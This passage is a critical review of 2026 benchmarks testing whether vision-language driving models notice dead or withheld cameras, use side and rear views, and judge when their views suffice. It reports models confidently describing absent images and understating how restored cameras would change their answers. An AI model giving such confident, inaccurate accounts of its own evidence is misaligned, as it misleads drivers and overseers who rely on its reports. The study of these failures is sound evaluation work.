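DriveBench's instructions may also make such reports less likely. The model is asked to use the images and must choose an option and explain the choice, with no invitation to report a bad picture. In a related test, Asadi and colleagues gave models 200 questions about images without the images or any other text. Leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of a kind common in benchmarks, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

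The *Mirage* questions were not about driving, and the whole input was missing rather than one view out of six. Five working pictures could make the black one stand out, or they could give the model enough to describe that it never mentions the black one. The *Mirage* results don't show which is more likely.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) hypothesises that models don't report failed cameras because their training data never contain absent or mismatched images. A model would then learn no particular behaviour for such images and fill in a likely one from the question. If this is right, better vision won't necessarily enable a model to report a dead camera, because it would need training examples in which reporting one is the correct response.

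Several 2026 studies come close to measuring whether driving models report a failed camera unprompted, but none seems to have done so. DriveAnswer withholds evidence but leaves every remaining picture intact, so it tests whether the model can judge if it has enough evidence, which doesn't require knowing that a camera has failed. Javadov and colleagues name the withheld cameras in the prompt. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines how camera corruption affects accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right). A drop in confidence would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't identify the failed camera.

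There is even less evidence on whether models notice frozen cameras. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested blackouts and frozen images on models that control robot arms. Frozen images led to more extreme joint movements, while blackouts after the gripper had closed could make the robot drop more objects. Both faults changed what the robot did, but that could happen without the model recognising them.

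A proper test would also need intact images, to catch false alarms. DriveBench's recognition results cover five groups of faults and no clean images, so they would not expose a model that reports a fault every time. This weakens one of its conclusions about LLaVA-1.5. Xie and colleagues credit this model with awareness because of its high scores on weather faults (61.60% for the 13B version) and motion faults (79.75%). The same model scored 15.50% on transmission errors and 24.08% on sensor faults. A model that tended to report blur or bad weather whatever the image showed would produce much the same pattern.

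Outside driving, models have trouble avoiding both unwarranted abstentions and answers to questions they should decline. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether models abstain from spatial questions when an object is hidden or the perspective is misleading. It reports precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, and recall, the share of warranted abstentions that the model made. No model exceeded 55% on both measures in either setting. Some abstained often but frequently without good reason, while others were more selective and missed most of the cases that warranted abstention.

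Even a low rate of false alarms would produce frequent false reports in a car. A model that checked working cameras twice a second, the rate of nuScenes keyframes, would make 7,200 checks an hour. If it wrongly reported a fault in 1% of them, it would make 72 false reports an hour. Requiring several reports in a row would remove many of these, but not those with a lasting cause, such as the unchanging picture during a long wait at a red light.

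## How much answers depend on the side and rear cameras

How well a model handles a missing view depends on how much it used that view while the camera worked. If a model ignores the rear camera, its answers don't get worse when that camera fails, and it is unlikely to mention the failure. Researchers use view ablation to measure how much a model relies on a view. They withhold one or more working cameras and compare the model's answers with and without them. Three recent driving benchmarks include a coarse version of this test that removes every camera except the front one.

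### Reading a drop in score

Suppose a share *d* of the questions depends on something the front camera doesn't show. On those questions, the model has accuracy *a* with all the cameras and accuracy *g* with the front camera alone. If nothing changes on the remaining questions, then

drop in score = *d* × (*a* − *g*).

A large drop shows that some questions required the other cameras and that the model got useful information from them. A drop near zero is harder to interpret. The other views may be redundant because the front picture already contains the answers, which makes *d* small. The model may be able to guess the answers from the wording, which makes *g* high. Or it may ignore or misread the extra pictures, so that *a* is hardly better than *g*.

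For example, suppose 40% of the questions need the side cameras, but the model's accuracy on those questions is only 55% with the cameras and 50% without them. Withholding the cameras lowers the total score by 2 points. The total also falls by 2 points if only 4% of the questions need the side cameras and the model's accuracy on those questions drops from 100% to 50%. A small drop can therefore come from a model that uses the side cameras badly or from a test with few questions that need them.

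The assumption about the remaining questions can also be wrong. Extra pictures make the input longer and may distract the model, so leaving them out can improve some answers, and those gains can hide losses on others.

### MVDriveBench with the front camera alone

Liu and colleagues built MVDriveBench (November 2026) to test reasoning that the front camera alone can't support. It has 4,303 questions about 2,418 videos from an NVIDIA driving dataset. To select clips, the team showed the front video to a large VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, and kept those where it judged the front view insufficient, such as lane changes, merges and junctions with crossing traffic. A model then described each six-view video in detail and wrote twelve questions with answers for each, and people removed the faulty ones. Fewer than two questions per video remain, so most of the model's questions seem to have been dropped.

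Liu and colleagues tested 23 models with all six views and again with the front view alone. The table shows six of the models. "Cross-view" questions test whether a model can follow objects from one camera's picture to another's, and "planning" questions ask what the car should do. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Overall, six views | Overall, front only | Cross-view, six views | Cross-view, front only | Planning, six views | Planning, front only |
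| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.7 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 65.1 | 89.4 | 42.7 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 | 55.6 | 91.1 | 40.5 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 | 52.4 | 63.5 | 16.5 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| People | 88.5 | not tested | 94.1 | not tested | 95.9 | not tested |

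Many models kept planning scores above 95 without the side and rear cameras, and some did better than people who had all six views. General driving knowledge is evidently enough to answer the planning questions, so they are a poor test of whether a model checks beside and behind the car.

The paper concludes from the ablation as a whole that the questions have "strong multi-view dependency". The losses of 15 to 17 points among the large open models support this, but the results of the best models do not. If a question needs a side camera, a better model can't make up for its absence. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 78.8 with the front camera alone, more than any other model scored with all six (GPT-5 came closest, at 78.7). On 4,303 questions, chance can shift a score near 80 by about a point either way, so GPT-5.5's 1.3-point loss is barely distinguishable from no loss.

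GPT-5.5 lost only 0.2 points on cross-view questions and 0.3 on identifying key objects, where the missing cameras should matter most, but it lost 3.0 on judging risk. GPT-5's losses were closer to what one would expect, at 12.2 points on cross-view questions and 10.6 on key objects. But it gained 6 points in each of two categories about how things were moving, and its overall loss was only 1.5 points.

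The formula allows a rough comparison of the models. A 17-point loss for Qwen2.5-VL-72B would mean that at least 17% of the questions need the other cameras, since *a* − *g* can't exceed 100 percentage points. If the share is exactly 17%, GPT-5.5 gained less than 8 points on those questions from the other cameras, and if the share is higher, it gained even less. So it must either guess these answers very well or make little use of five of its six views.

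### Identical scores

This calculation assumes that the open models' losses come from missing information, but some of the cross-view scores are a reason to doubt that. Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-VL-30B and MiMoEmbodied-7B all scored 14.6 on the cross-view questions. With the front camera alone, the same three models and GLM-4.1V-9B all scored 14.3. On questions about the car's own motion, 52.1 appears eight times across the two runs.

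Models that compared the pictures would be unlikely to all get the same score. More likely, they all gave the same answer to every question, and that answer is correct for 14.6% of the questions. Three of the models with repeated scores are "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before answering, so a scoring program that misread their replies could also have produced the repeated scores. In either case, removing the cameras can't lower the scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.1 on the car's own motion and 81.2 on risk in both runs.

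If the cross-view questions are mostly yes-or-no and the score of 14.6 came from giving nearly the same answer every time, always giving the opposite answer would score about 85. InternVL3-78B's 91.1 would then be only a few points better than a constant answer, and GPT-5.5's 76.7 would be worse than one. Liu and colleagues interpret the 76.5 points between 14.6 and 91.1 as a difference in how well models link objects across cameras, but most of that gap could come from which answer each model tends to give.

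InternVL3-78B's fall from 91.1 to 40.5 would also have a different interpretation. Asked whether a van in one view is the same van as in another, a model with only the front picture might switch from "yes" to "no" because it can't find the second van. That would show that the model reacted to the missing views, but not that it had matched the van across views when it had them. Gemini 3 Pro's rise to 87.3 could mean that it said "yes" more often. These explanations are guesswork until Liu and colleagues report how often "yes" and "no" are each the correct answer.

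### Model-written questions and missing controls

The selection step also doesn't ensure that questions need the side and rear cameras, because Qwen3.5-397B judged whether a clip needed more than the front view before anyone had written a question about it. A clip of a lane change may well need the rear cameras, but a question about it may be answerable without them. One published example asks for a summary of the surrounding traffic, and the reference answer is that traffic is heavy, which the front camera can usually show on its own.

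Liu and colleagues also estimated what share of the questions in each of the 12 categories needs several views. By their estimates, not every question does. Models tended to score lower in categories where the share was higher, which fits the paper's argument. The trend is weak evidence, though, because there are only 12 categories and they differ in many other ways.

Because a model wrote the reference answers, a high score may partly reflect agreement with that model. People scored 77.7 on predicting what other road users intended to do. GPT-4o scored 85.3, and MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, which scored only 54.4 overall, scored 82.7. The reference answers probably favour the kind of guess a model makes, since a model this weak overall is unlikely to understand intentions better than people do.

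Qwen3-8B graded the short and free-form answers using the question, the reference answer, the reasoning behind it and the reply, but not the video. If the reference is wrong, a reply that correctly describes the clip loses points, and the grader can't detect the error. The average excludes replies without a valid score, so a model's two scores may cover somewhat different questions. Liu and colleagues don't say how many replies were excluded.

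Two controls would help more than any change to the grading. Running the models with no images would show how well they can score from the wording alone. The second control would test people who watch only the front video. If their score fell from 88.5 to, say, 55, most of the questions would clearly need the other cameras, and GPT-5.5's 78.8 would have to come from cues that people don't use. If they still scored 80, the benchmark's answers would depend on the side cameras much less than intended.

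*WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a run without images for a similar benchmark. Its recordings come from cars with eight cameras and include rare, dangerous situations. Seven annotators with driving-research experience wrote the questions and all four answer options, so no grading model is needed. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score builds up on questions about still images. The paper gives a single score for the run without images and doesn't specify whether that score also covers the video questions.

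| What the model receives | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a random guess) | 25.0% | – |
| Question and options | 39.7% | 14.7 points |
| Front view added | 58.1% | 18.4 points |
| Two more forward views added | 58.8% | 0.7 points |
| All eight views | 62.4% | 3.6 points |

The text raised scores more than three times as much as the seven additional cameras did. Across six models, using all eight views instead of only the front one added between 1.3 and 7.6 points. Yu and colleagues had trained one of these models on their own data. With the front view alone, it scored 70.8% on still images, well above the version without that training using all eight views.

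Yu and colleagues conclude that side and rear evidence matters for safety. It certainly can, and people scored 96.1% on the same questions with all the views. But the models gained little from the extra cameras, either because few questions needed them or because the models used them poorly. Testing people with only the front view would help here too.

### Naming the camera with the evidence

Another approach is to leave all six cameras on and ask the model which one supports its answer. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for this in June 2026. Later papers call it GoldenView, after its term for the view that supports the answer. It has 122 questions about 73 nuScenes scenes, covering why a conflict between road users arose, what would happen if something were different, or what someone is about to do.

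To find the evidence views, the team searched the nuScenes annotations for events such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle cutting in. A program projected the 3D box of the road user involved into all six images and proposed the camera that showed it. Graduate students then inspected all the views, checked that the proposed one contained the evidence, and revised or removed the question if another view was equally good. They also kept a few questions that can't be answered from any of the cameras, and the correct choice for these is "none".

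The models performed three tasks: naming the camera, answering when given only the evidence view, and doing both at once with all six views. The percentages by region imply that 88 questions have their evidence in front, 26 at the side, 2 at the rear and 6 in no view, although the last number is 5 in the paper's text. All the answers in this table are multiple-choice.

| Model | Right camera, all questions | Right camera, front evidence | Right camera, side evidence | Right answer, given the evidence view | Camera and answer both right |
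| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 82.6% | 96.6% | 46.2% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 88.6% | 53.8% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 87.5% | 57.7% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 79.5% | 30.8% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 73.9% | 38.5% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% | 8.4% |

The overall scores look respectable mainly because most of the evidence is in front. If "front" means the front camera alone, as seems likely, a program that always named that camera would score 72%, close to Gemini and well above the open models. The scores on side questions are more informative, and even Gemini, the best model on these, found the right camera for only 15 of 26. The two rear questions are too few to support any conclusion about the rear camera.

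Wang and colleagues report that the six models answered correctly but named the wrong camera in 192 of 732 cases, or 26%. But this figure combines two tasks. It takes the camera from the task with six views and the answer from the task in which the model received the correct picture. It therefore doesn't show that a model answered correctly while relying on the wrong camera. One weak model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accounts for 86 of the 192 cases.

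A contest based on the benchmark provides a cleaner figure. In *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 choose the camera and the answer together for each of the contest's 59 test questions. It answered 54 questions correctly (91.5%), chose the right camera for 44 (74.6%), and did both for 42 (71.2%). When it chose the wrong camera, it still answered 12 of 15 questions correctly, compared with 42 of 44 when it chose the right one.

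The organisers' baseline named the right camera for 78.0% of the questions, more than GPT-5.6. Averaged over the six cameras, however, it scored 16.7%, or one in six, the same score a program would get by naming the same camera every time. On this fairer measure, GPT-5.6 scored 65.8%. Wang, Hu and colleagues raised the share with both parts right to 84.75% by adding models and checks, but these checks used the known answers to related questions and feedback from earlier submissions, neither of which a car would have.

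A model can name the wrong camera and still reason well. In one of Wang, Hu and colleagues' examples, a red parked car is most prominent in the front-right picture, but the annotated evidence is in the front picture, which shows how the car narrows the lane. A model that names the front-right camera has found the right car but picked a debatable view. A model could also use the right picture but name the wrong one. The annotated views still generally matter for the answers. When Javadov and colleagues split the six views into halves, all ten of their models were more accurate with the half containing the evidence view, by a median of 27.9 points.

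### Counting across cameras

Some questions require more than one camera view. To count the cyclists around the car, a model has to check all six images and count each cyclist only once, even if the cyclist appears in two overlapping views or passes from one camera to the next.

In August 2026, *CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues) tested this with 6,000 questions about recordings from driving, surveillance, robotics and people performing skilled tasks. The driving recordings come from nuScenes. For counting questions, the correct answer is the number of distinct individuals of one class that the annotations list over the whole clip. GPT-5.2 worded the questions, and no one checked them by hand.

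Eleven models scored between 27.5% and 47.8% on counting in the driving scenes. GPT-5.2 scored highest, but Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 46.6%. Part of the difficulty comes from the set-up, since most models received only 16 frames per camera and the InternVL models 8. In a 20-second scene, 16 frames are more than a second apart, so a pedestrian who appears briefly between two frames is included in the correct count but isn't visible to the model.

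Shah and colleagues repeated the driving questions on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, using only the front camera. They also tried tiling the six views into one image per moment instead of sending each camera's frames separately.

| Input to Qwen2.5-7B | Counting | Spatial relations | Timing of events | Order of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six cameras, separate frames | 27.5% | 45.9% | 21.6% | 24.4% |
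| Front camera only | 18.7% | 41.5% | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| Six cameras, tiled | 38.0% | 46.3% | 26.2% | 39.6% |

The model's counting score fell by 8.8 points without the side and rear cameras, as expected if the model was using them. Tiling the same six views instead of supplying them as separate frames raised the score by 10.5 points, so the arrangement of the images affected this model's counting slightly more than removing five of the cameras did. A front-only test with separate frames therefore underestimates how much the side and rear views could contribute.

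The two columns about events show what happens when *a* is low. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and the model scored 21.6% and 24.4% with all the cameras. It did no better than chance on the timing questions to begin with, so the unchanged score doesn't mean that the side cameras are redundant. Shah and colleagues suggest that the gain on ordering events came from removing distracting views. That may be right, although the score was even higher with the tiled input, which included all six views.

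*CrossView* also includes questions about which camera gives the best view of an activity, but Shah and colleagues used them only for surveillance and skilled-task recordings. The models scored between 20% and 35% on the skilled-task recordings, where random guessing would give about 25%, and only a little higher on the surveillance recordings. These results suggest that choosing a view is hard in general, but GoldenView is more direct evidence for driving.

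### What a model needs before it can lose a camera

When the back-left camera fails in the cyclist example, a model can judge the lane change properly only if it can identify that the decision depends on that camera. GoldenView's side questions test this ability while all the cameras work, and the strongest models chose correctly only about half the time. A model that would have relied on the front view anyway has no basis for lowering its confidence in its answer when the back-left image goes black.

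A model also has to judge correctly which direction things are from the car. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a construction fence stands to the right of the car, but a model given all six views put it in front. The front-right and back-right cameras face the fence almost directly, and the model seems to have confused the front of the picture with the front of the car. A model that makes this error can't work out which part of the road a dead camera has left uncovered.

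Earlier images help only if the model can recognise the same road user in different views. If it can't connect the cyclist in the rear image with the one who later appears in the back-left image, it can't infer after the failure that the cyclist has probably moved into the gap. The low counting scores suggest that models don't reliably match road users across views, though the scores also reflect errors in spotting and counting objects.

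A more precise ablation would remove one camera at a time. For each question that a model answers correctly with six views and wrongly with none, researchers could withhold the view containing the evidence, then restore it and withhold an unrelated view. A model that uses its cameras properly should lose accuracy only when the evidence view is missing. If it loses about the same accuracy in both cases, the change of input is probably disturbing it. If it loses none in either, it is finding the answer elsewhere, perhaps in an overlapping view. MVDriveBench, WaymoQA and CrossView can't distinguish these possibilities because they remove the side and rear cameras in groups.

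## Whether models know when the remaining cameras are not enough

View ablation measures how much a missing camera changes a model's answers, but not whether the model can predict the change. In the cyclist example, even if the back-left picture would change a model's answer, the model could still be useful without it if it warned that this might happen. In September 2026, Javadov and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether models give such warnings. They asked models whether half of the cameras were enough, then restored the other half to check the models' judgements.

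### The restore-the-view experiment

The driving questions come from the part of GoldenView that has published answers. It contains 55 multiple-choice questions about 53 nuScenes scenes: 27 about causes, 15 about what would happen if something were different, and 13 about what someone intends to do. Wang and colleagues marked one evidence view for 52 of the questions. The other three have no decisive view.

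For each question, a program split the six cameras into two sets of three, Set A and Set B, effectively at random and without using the annotation. The evidence view was in Set A for 25 questions and in Set B for 27. Each model answered every question once with each set, so it had the evidence view in only one of the two runs.

In one published example, the question is which visible constraints make moving to the right more feasible than continuing straight. The model gets labelled pictures from the front, rear and front-left cameras, and a line listing the front-right, back-right and back-left cameras as withheld. The correct option is that a truck, a worker and a narrowed lane obstruct the way ahead, but there is still room to pass on the right. Two other options attribute it to a red light and an oncoming vehicle, and the last is that the frame doesn't provide enough evidence.

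In a single reply, the model has to do three things:

1. Choose an option using the three views.
2. Name the option it would choose if it also had the other three views.
3. State whether its views are "sufficient", meaning that the others would not change the answer, or "insufficient", meaning that they would.

In a separate run, the model gets all six pictures and only has to answer the question. This run shows whether the withheld views change the answer.

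### Predicted and executed change

For one question and one set of cameras, let *h* be the model's answer with half of the views, *e* the answer it expects to give with all six, and *s* the answer it actually gives with all six. If P stands for a share of the questions, the measures are:

- predicted change = P(*e* ≠ *h*)
- executed change = P(*s* ≠ *h*)
- precision = P(*s* ≠ *h*, among questions where the model called its views insufficient)
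- recall = P(the model called its views insufficient, among questions where *s* ≠ *h*)

A silent sufficiency failure is a question for which the model calls its views sufficient and *s* ≠ *h*. The share of all questions that fail in this way is

silent sufficiency failures = executed change × (1 − recall).

All of these measures compare a model's account of itself with its behaviour, without using the correct answer, so a model can score perfectly and still be wrong about the road.

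Javadov and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each model has one result for Set A and one for Set B. The table gives the median and range of these 20 results.

| Measure | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted change | 1.8% | 0–18.2% |
| Executed change | 28.7% | 7.3–50.0% |
| Views called insufficient | 16.5% | 0–58.2% |
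| Precision | 100% | 28.1–100% |
| Recall | 58.6% | 0–100% |

Executed change was higher than predicted change in all 20 results. To see what the medians would mean together, take 100 questions and round to whole numbers:

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls its views insufficient | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Model calls its views sufficient | 12 | 71 | 83 |
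| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The model flags its remaining views as insufficient for 17 of the 100 questions, and restoring the missing views changes its answer to all 17. Restoring them also changes its answer to 12 questions it didn't flag, which are the silent failures. Overall, 71% of answers stay the same, compared with 71 of 83, or about 86%, when the model calls its views sufficient. Its judgment that the views are sufficient therefore carries some information, but is wrong about one time in seven.

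This example is only an illustration, because the researchers took each median separately and no single model has to match all of them. For instance, the median difference between executed and predicted change is 23.6 points, while subtracting the two medians gives 26.9. Some results are very different from the example. The highest flagging rate, 58.2%, is 32 of 55 questions, and the lowest precision, 28.1%, is 9 of 32. These two figures probably come from the same result, in which a model flagged more than half of the questions and was wrong about most of those it flagged.

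The median precision of 100% is also based on few cases. A model that flags 16.5% of 55 questions flags nine, and it would not be very surprising for all nine to be correct even if the model's true precision were 75%. Random flags would have a precision equal to the executed change, about 29%, so the typical model clearly does better than chance.

The annotated evidence views give another way to check the flags. Of the 110 inputs with half of the views, 52 (47%) lacked the evidence view. Even if every flag was correct, a model that flagged 16.5% of its inputs could have caught only about a third of the inputs that lacked it. Leaving the rest unflagged was not necessarily a mistake, since models can sometimes answer without the annotated view.

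### Expecting a change without knowing the new answer

The typical model called its views insufficient about nine times as often as it named a different answer. These replies seem to contradict each other, because choosing "insufficient" implies that the other views would change the answer. The conflict is clearest in the two smallest Gemma models, E2B and E4B, which flagged a median of 43.9% of inputs as insufficient but had a median predicted change of zero.

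Predicting no change can be sensible even when a change is likely. Suppose a model answers A with three views and assigns a 40% chance to choosing A with all six, and chances of 30%, 20% and 10% to the other options. Its best prediction is still A, even though it estimates a 60% chance that its answer would change. A model that predicted its own answers as well as possible could therefore have a predicted change of zero and an executed change of 60%.

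The contrast between 1.8% and 28.7% may therefore overstate how inaccurate the models' self-assessments are. The sufficiency claim is the fairer test, because a model can label its views insufficient without predicting the new answer.

However, the sufficiency claim doesn't let a model express how unsure it is. Suppose a model correctly estimated a 30% chance that the missing camera would change its answer to each question. "Sufficient" would be the more accurate choice every time, so all of its changed answers would count as silent failures despite the correct estimate. In a car, a 30% chance of a changed answer is surely worth reporting.

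Asking the model for a probability would solve both problems. Researchers could then test calibration directly, for example by checking whether answers that a model gives a 70% chance of surviving survive 70% of the time. Javadov and colleagues didn't collect probabilities, so their results can't show how well calibrated these models are when cameras are missing.

### Changing the wording of the question

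The standard prompt tells the model to repeat its option if the added images would not change it. This instruction alone could lower the predicted change, so Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings with Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives the driving results, based on both models and two sets of cameras.

| Wording | Median predicted change | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6.7% | 0–16.7% |
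| Without the instruction to repeat | 6.7% | 0–33.3% |
| Neutral, with the questions reordered | 14.8% | 7.3–25.9% |
| Keeping and changing the answer described as equally expected | 13.0% | 9.1–31.5% |
| "Insufficient" listed before "sufficient" | 5.7% | 0–20.4% |

The median executed change for the same two models was 25.7%, still well above every median in the table. Javadov and colleagues conclude that rewording the prompt doesn't close the gap. That is a fair summary of their four tasks, but three of those have nothing to do with driving, and the driving results are less stable than the conclusion suggests. Neutral wording more than doubled the predicted change. In at least one of the four driving results, the model predicted more changes than actually occurred when given the wording that produced the most predicted changes.

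### When the self-report alters the answer

Asking a model for a self-report can change its answer. When the eight open models had half of the views, asking changed a median of 19.0% of their answers, even though the pictures were the same. It also lowered accuracy by a median of 7.3 points.

Comparing *h*, which comes from a run with a self-report, with *s*, which comes from a run without one, could inflate the executed change, because an answer might differ due to the prompt rather than the restored cameras. Javadov and colleagues therefore recalculated the executed change for the open models with matching prompts. The median was 29.1% with the mixed prompts, 32.7% when both runs included a self-report and 26.2% when neither did, so the difference in prompts explains little of the executed change.

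Aside from the change of prompt, a model might switch options just because going from three pictures to six makes the input longer and rearranges it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this sensitivity from the effect of what the restored views show.

The published rates of change pool inputs with and without the evidence view, so it is unclear how many of the individual changes came from the content of the restored views. The restored views do matter, however. Accuracy is reported separately, and the half with the evidence view had a median advantage of 27.9 points. This advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since the uncertainty interval excluded zero for all ten models.

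### Results for each model

Averaging the paper's accuracy figures for each model over the two sets counts each annotated question once with its evidence view and once without it. The last column comes from another part of the study, in which the models had all six views and stated what they would have answered from each half alone. It shows how often a model's statement implied that only the half with the evidence view would lead to its answer.

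| Model | Accuracy, six views | Accuracy, three views | Accuracy, three views and self-report | Credited only the half with the evidence view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.5% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.1% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 92.7% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 90.9% | 87.3% | 74.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.5% | 82.7% | 65.5% | 15.4% |
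| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.5% | 66.4% | 61.8% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.1% | 70.9% | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 81.8% | 63.6% | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80.0% | 62.7% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 49.1% | 47.3% | 44.5% | 36.7% |

With three views, the self-report did not change GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy and barely changed Claude Sonnet 5's, but Qwen3.5 9B's fell by 17 points. Part of that drop was due to formatting, since about 15% of Qwen's self-report replies were unusable and counted as wrong.

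GPT-5.6 Terra can evidently answer most of these questions without the annotated camera. With half of the views, it gave 97 correct answers out of 110. At most 58 of those came from the 52 cases where it had the annotated camera and the two attempts at each of the three questions that have no annotated camera. So it answered at least 39 of 52 questions correctly without the annotated camera, or 75%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same calculation gives at least 73% for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B and at least 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.

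Neighbouring cameras may have shown part of the evidence, and the wording of the questions may also have helped. In the published example, the question already states that moving right is more feasible, and only the correct option mentions a way past on the right. Javadov and colleagues didn't run the driving questions without images, so how much the wording contributed is unknown.

The last column suggests that models are better at identifying the relevant view when they can see it. Across all ten models, when a model's statement singled out one half, that half contained the evidence view in 283 of 291 cases. But these statements poorly predicted which views the models needed for their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 singled out the half with the evidence view for 43 of the 52 questions. For only 18 of those 43, it gave the same answer with that half as with all six views, but a different answer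 with the other half. More often, it would have given the same answer with either half.

Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its dependence on one half of the cameras when it had all six views, while the typical model understated the effect of the withheld cameras when it had three. Both errors could arise if models report which picture looks relevant instead of working out how their own answers would change. A model with all six pictures would name the one that shows the obstructing truck, but a model with three could not report anything relevant in the pictures it wasn't given.

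It is easier to score well in this column than it looks, because GoldenView's questions rely mostly on the front camera. The evidence is in the front camera for 38 of the 52 questions and in another forward-facing camera for 10 more. Given the random split, a program that always picked the half with the front camera would be right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than any of the models.

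The bias limits the main result too. Most questions test whether a model detects that the view ahead is missing, which is the easiest gap to recognise as serious. Only two questions depend on the back-left camera, which captures the cyclist, and one each on the back-right and rear cameras. A model could score well by reporting that its views are insufficient whenever the front camera is missing, even if it never gave a warning before an unsafe lane change.

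### Changed answers and wrong answers

A silent sufficiency failure can occur even when the model's answer about the road is right, because a model may answer correctly with three views and switch to a wrong option with six. Gemma 4 E2B was slightly more accurate with Set B alone (52.7%) than with all the cameras (49.1%), so restoring the other views made at least as many of its answers wrong as it corrected.

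An unchanged answer doesn't prove safety either. Suppose a model ignores the back-left camera and answers that the left lane is clear with or without that picture, even though the picture shows a cyclist there. Restoring the picture doesn't change the answer, so the model's answer that its views were sufficient counts as accurate. By this measure, a model that never uses its side cameras can look more reliable than one that uses them but sometimes fails to predict their effect.

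"Sufficient" can also mislead in the question about moving to the right. According to the annotation, the front camera is enough because it shows the obstruction and the space to pass. But the withheld front-right and back-right cameras cover the lane the car would move into. A model can therefore correctly answer the question and label its views sufficient for that answer, yet have no view of a vehicle coming up on the right.

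The option for insufficient evidence also complicates the count. A model might choose it with three views and the correct explanation with six. That is a reasonable response to the missing cameras, but it counts as a changed answer. If the model also rated the three views sufficient, because they were enough to determine which option to choose, the case would count as a silent failure even though the model had answered that the evidence was insufficient.

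### The notice and thinking mode

Models would probably call their views insufficient less often without the line that names the withheld cameras, but Javadov and colleagues didn't test the driving questions without it.

The main results also come from models answering without extended reasoning. Some of the open models used up their output limit on reasoning before they reached an answer, so the researchers switched reasoning off for all ten. They repeated the test with reasoning on for Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which usually finished their replies.

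| Median for Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted change | 0% | 0% |
| Executed change | 32.8% | 42.0% |
| Views called insufficient | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Precision | 58.2% | 66.2% |
| Recall | 62.9% | 76.2% |

With reasoning, the models flagged more of the questions whose answers later changed, and a larger share of their flags were right. Their answers also changed more often, but the median change they predicted stayed at zero. The improvement in the flags is encouraging but uncertain because the samples are small, with only 40 usable questions in one result. The models tested were also the smallest Gemma models in the study, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 may gain more or less from reasoning.

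With 55 questions, even a single model's executed change is imprecise. A rate of 29% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Testing ten models doesn't reduce that margin much, because they all answered the same questions and may have changed their answers on the same ones.

### Removing the supporting camera in DriveAnswer

The DriveAnswer benchmark tests a similar ability on more questions, though with smaller models. In 201 of its test questions, one picture doesn't show enough and a second camera supplies the missing evidence. Nguyen and colleagues gave five open models each of these questions with and without the second camera. The prompt labelled the pictures supplied but did not list any as withheld, and the models could abstain.

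| Model | Answered with the supporting camera | Answered without it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | 54.7% | 1.0% | 53.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 0.0% | 51.7 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 73.1% | 46.8% | 26.4 points |
| Molmo2-ER | 20.4% | 3.0% | 17.4 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.7% | 54.7% | 6.0 points |

The difference is the most informative column, because these questions seem to have had only one answer apart from abstaining. When the supporting camera was present, each model's correct answers and abstentions added up to exactly 100%, so no model gave a wrong answer. A typical question is whether another camera can recover the identity of a silver sedan. If the only alternative to "yes" is to abstain, a model that answers at random will have the same rate in both columns.

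InternVL3.5-8B answered only slightly more often with the supporting camera than without it, so its abstentions indicate very little about whether the evidence was there. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B almost never answered without that camera, which looks much safer, but they also abstained on nearly half of the questions they could have answered. Because the version without the camera contains fewer images, a model could partly tell the two versions apart by counting the images.

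A model that declines to answer when a camera is missing may still answer when other evidence is missing. Qwen3-VL-8B never answered when the supporting camera was absent, but when a question asked whether something was moving and the earlier and later images were missing, it answered 98.3% of the time. Some of these guesses are reasonable, since a still picture can show a pedestrian in mid-stride.

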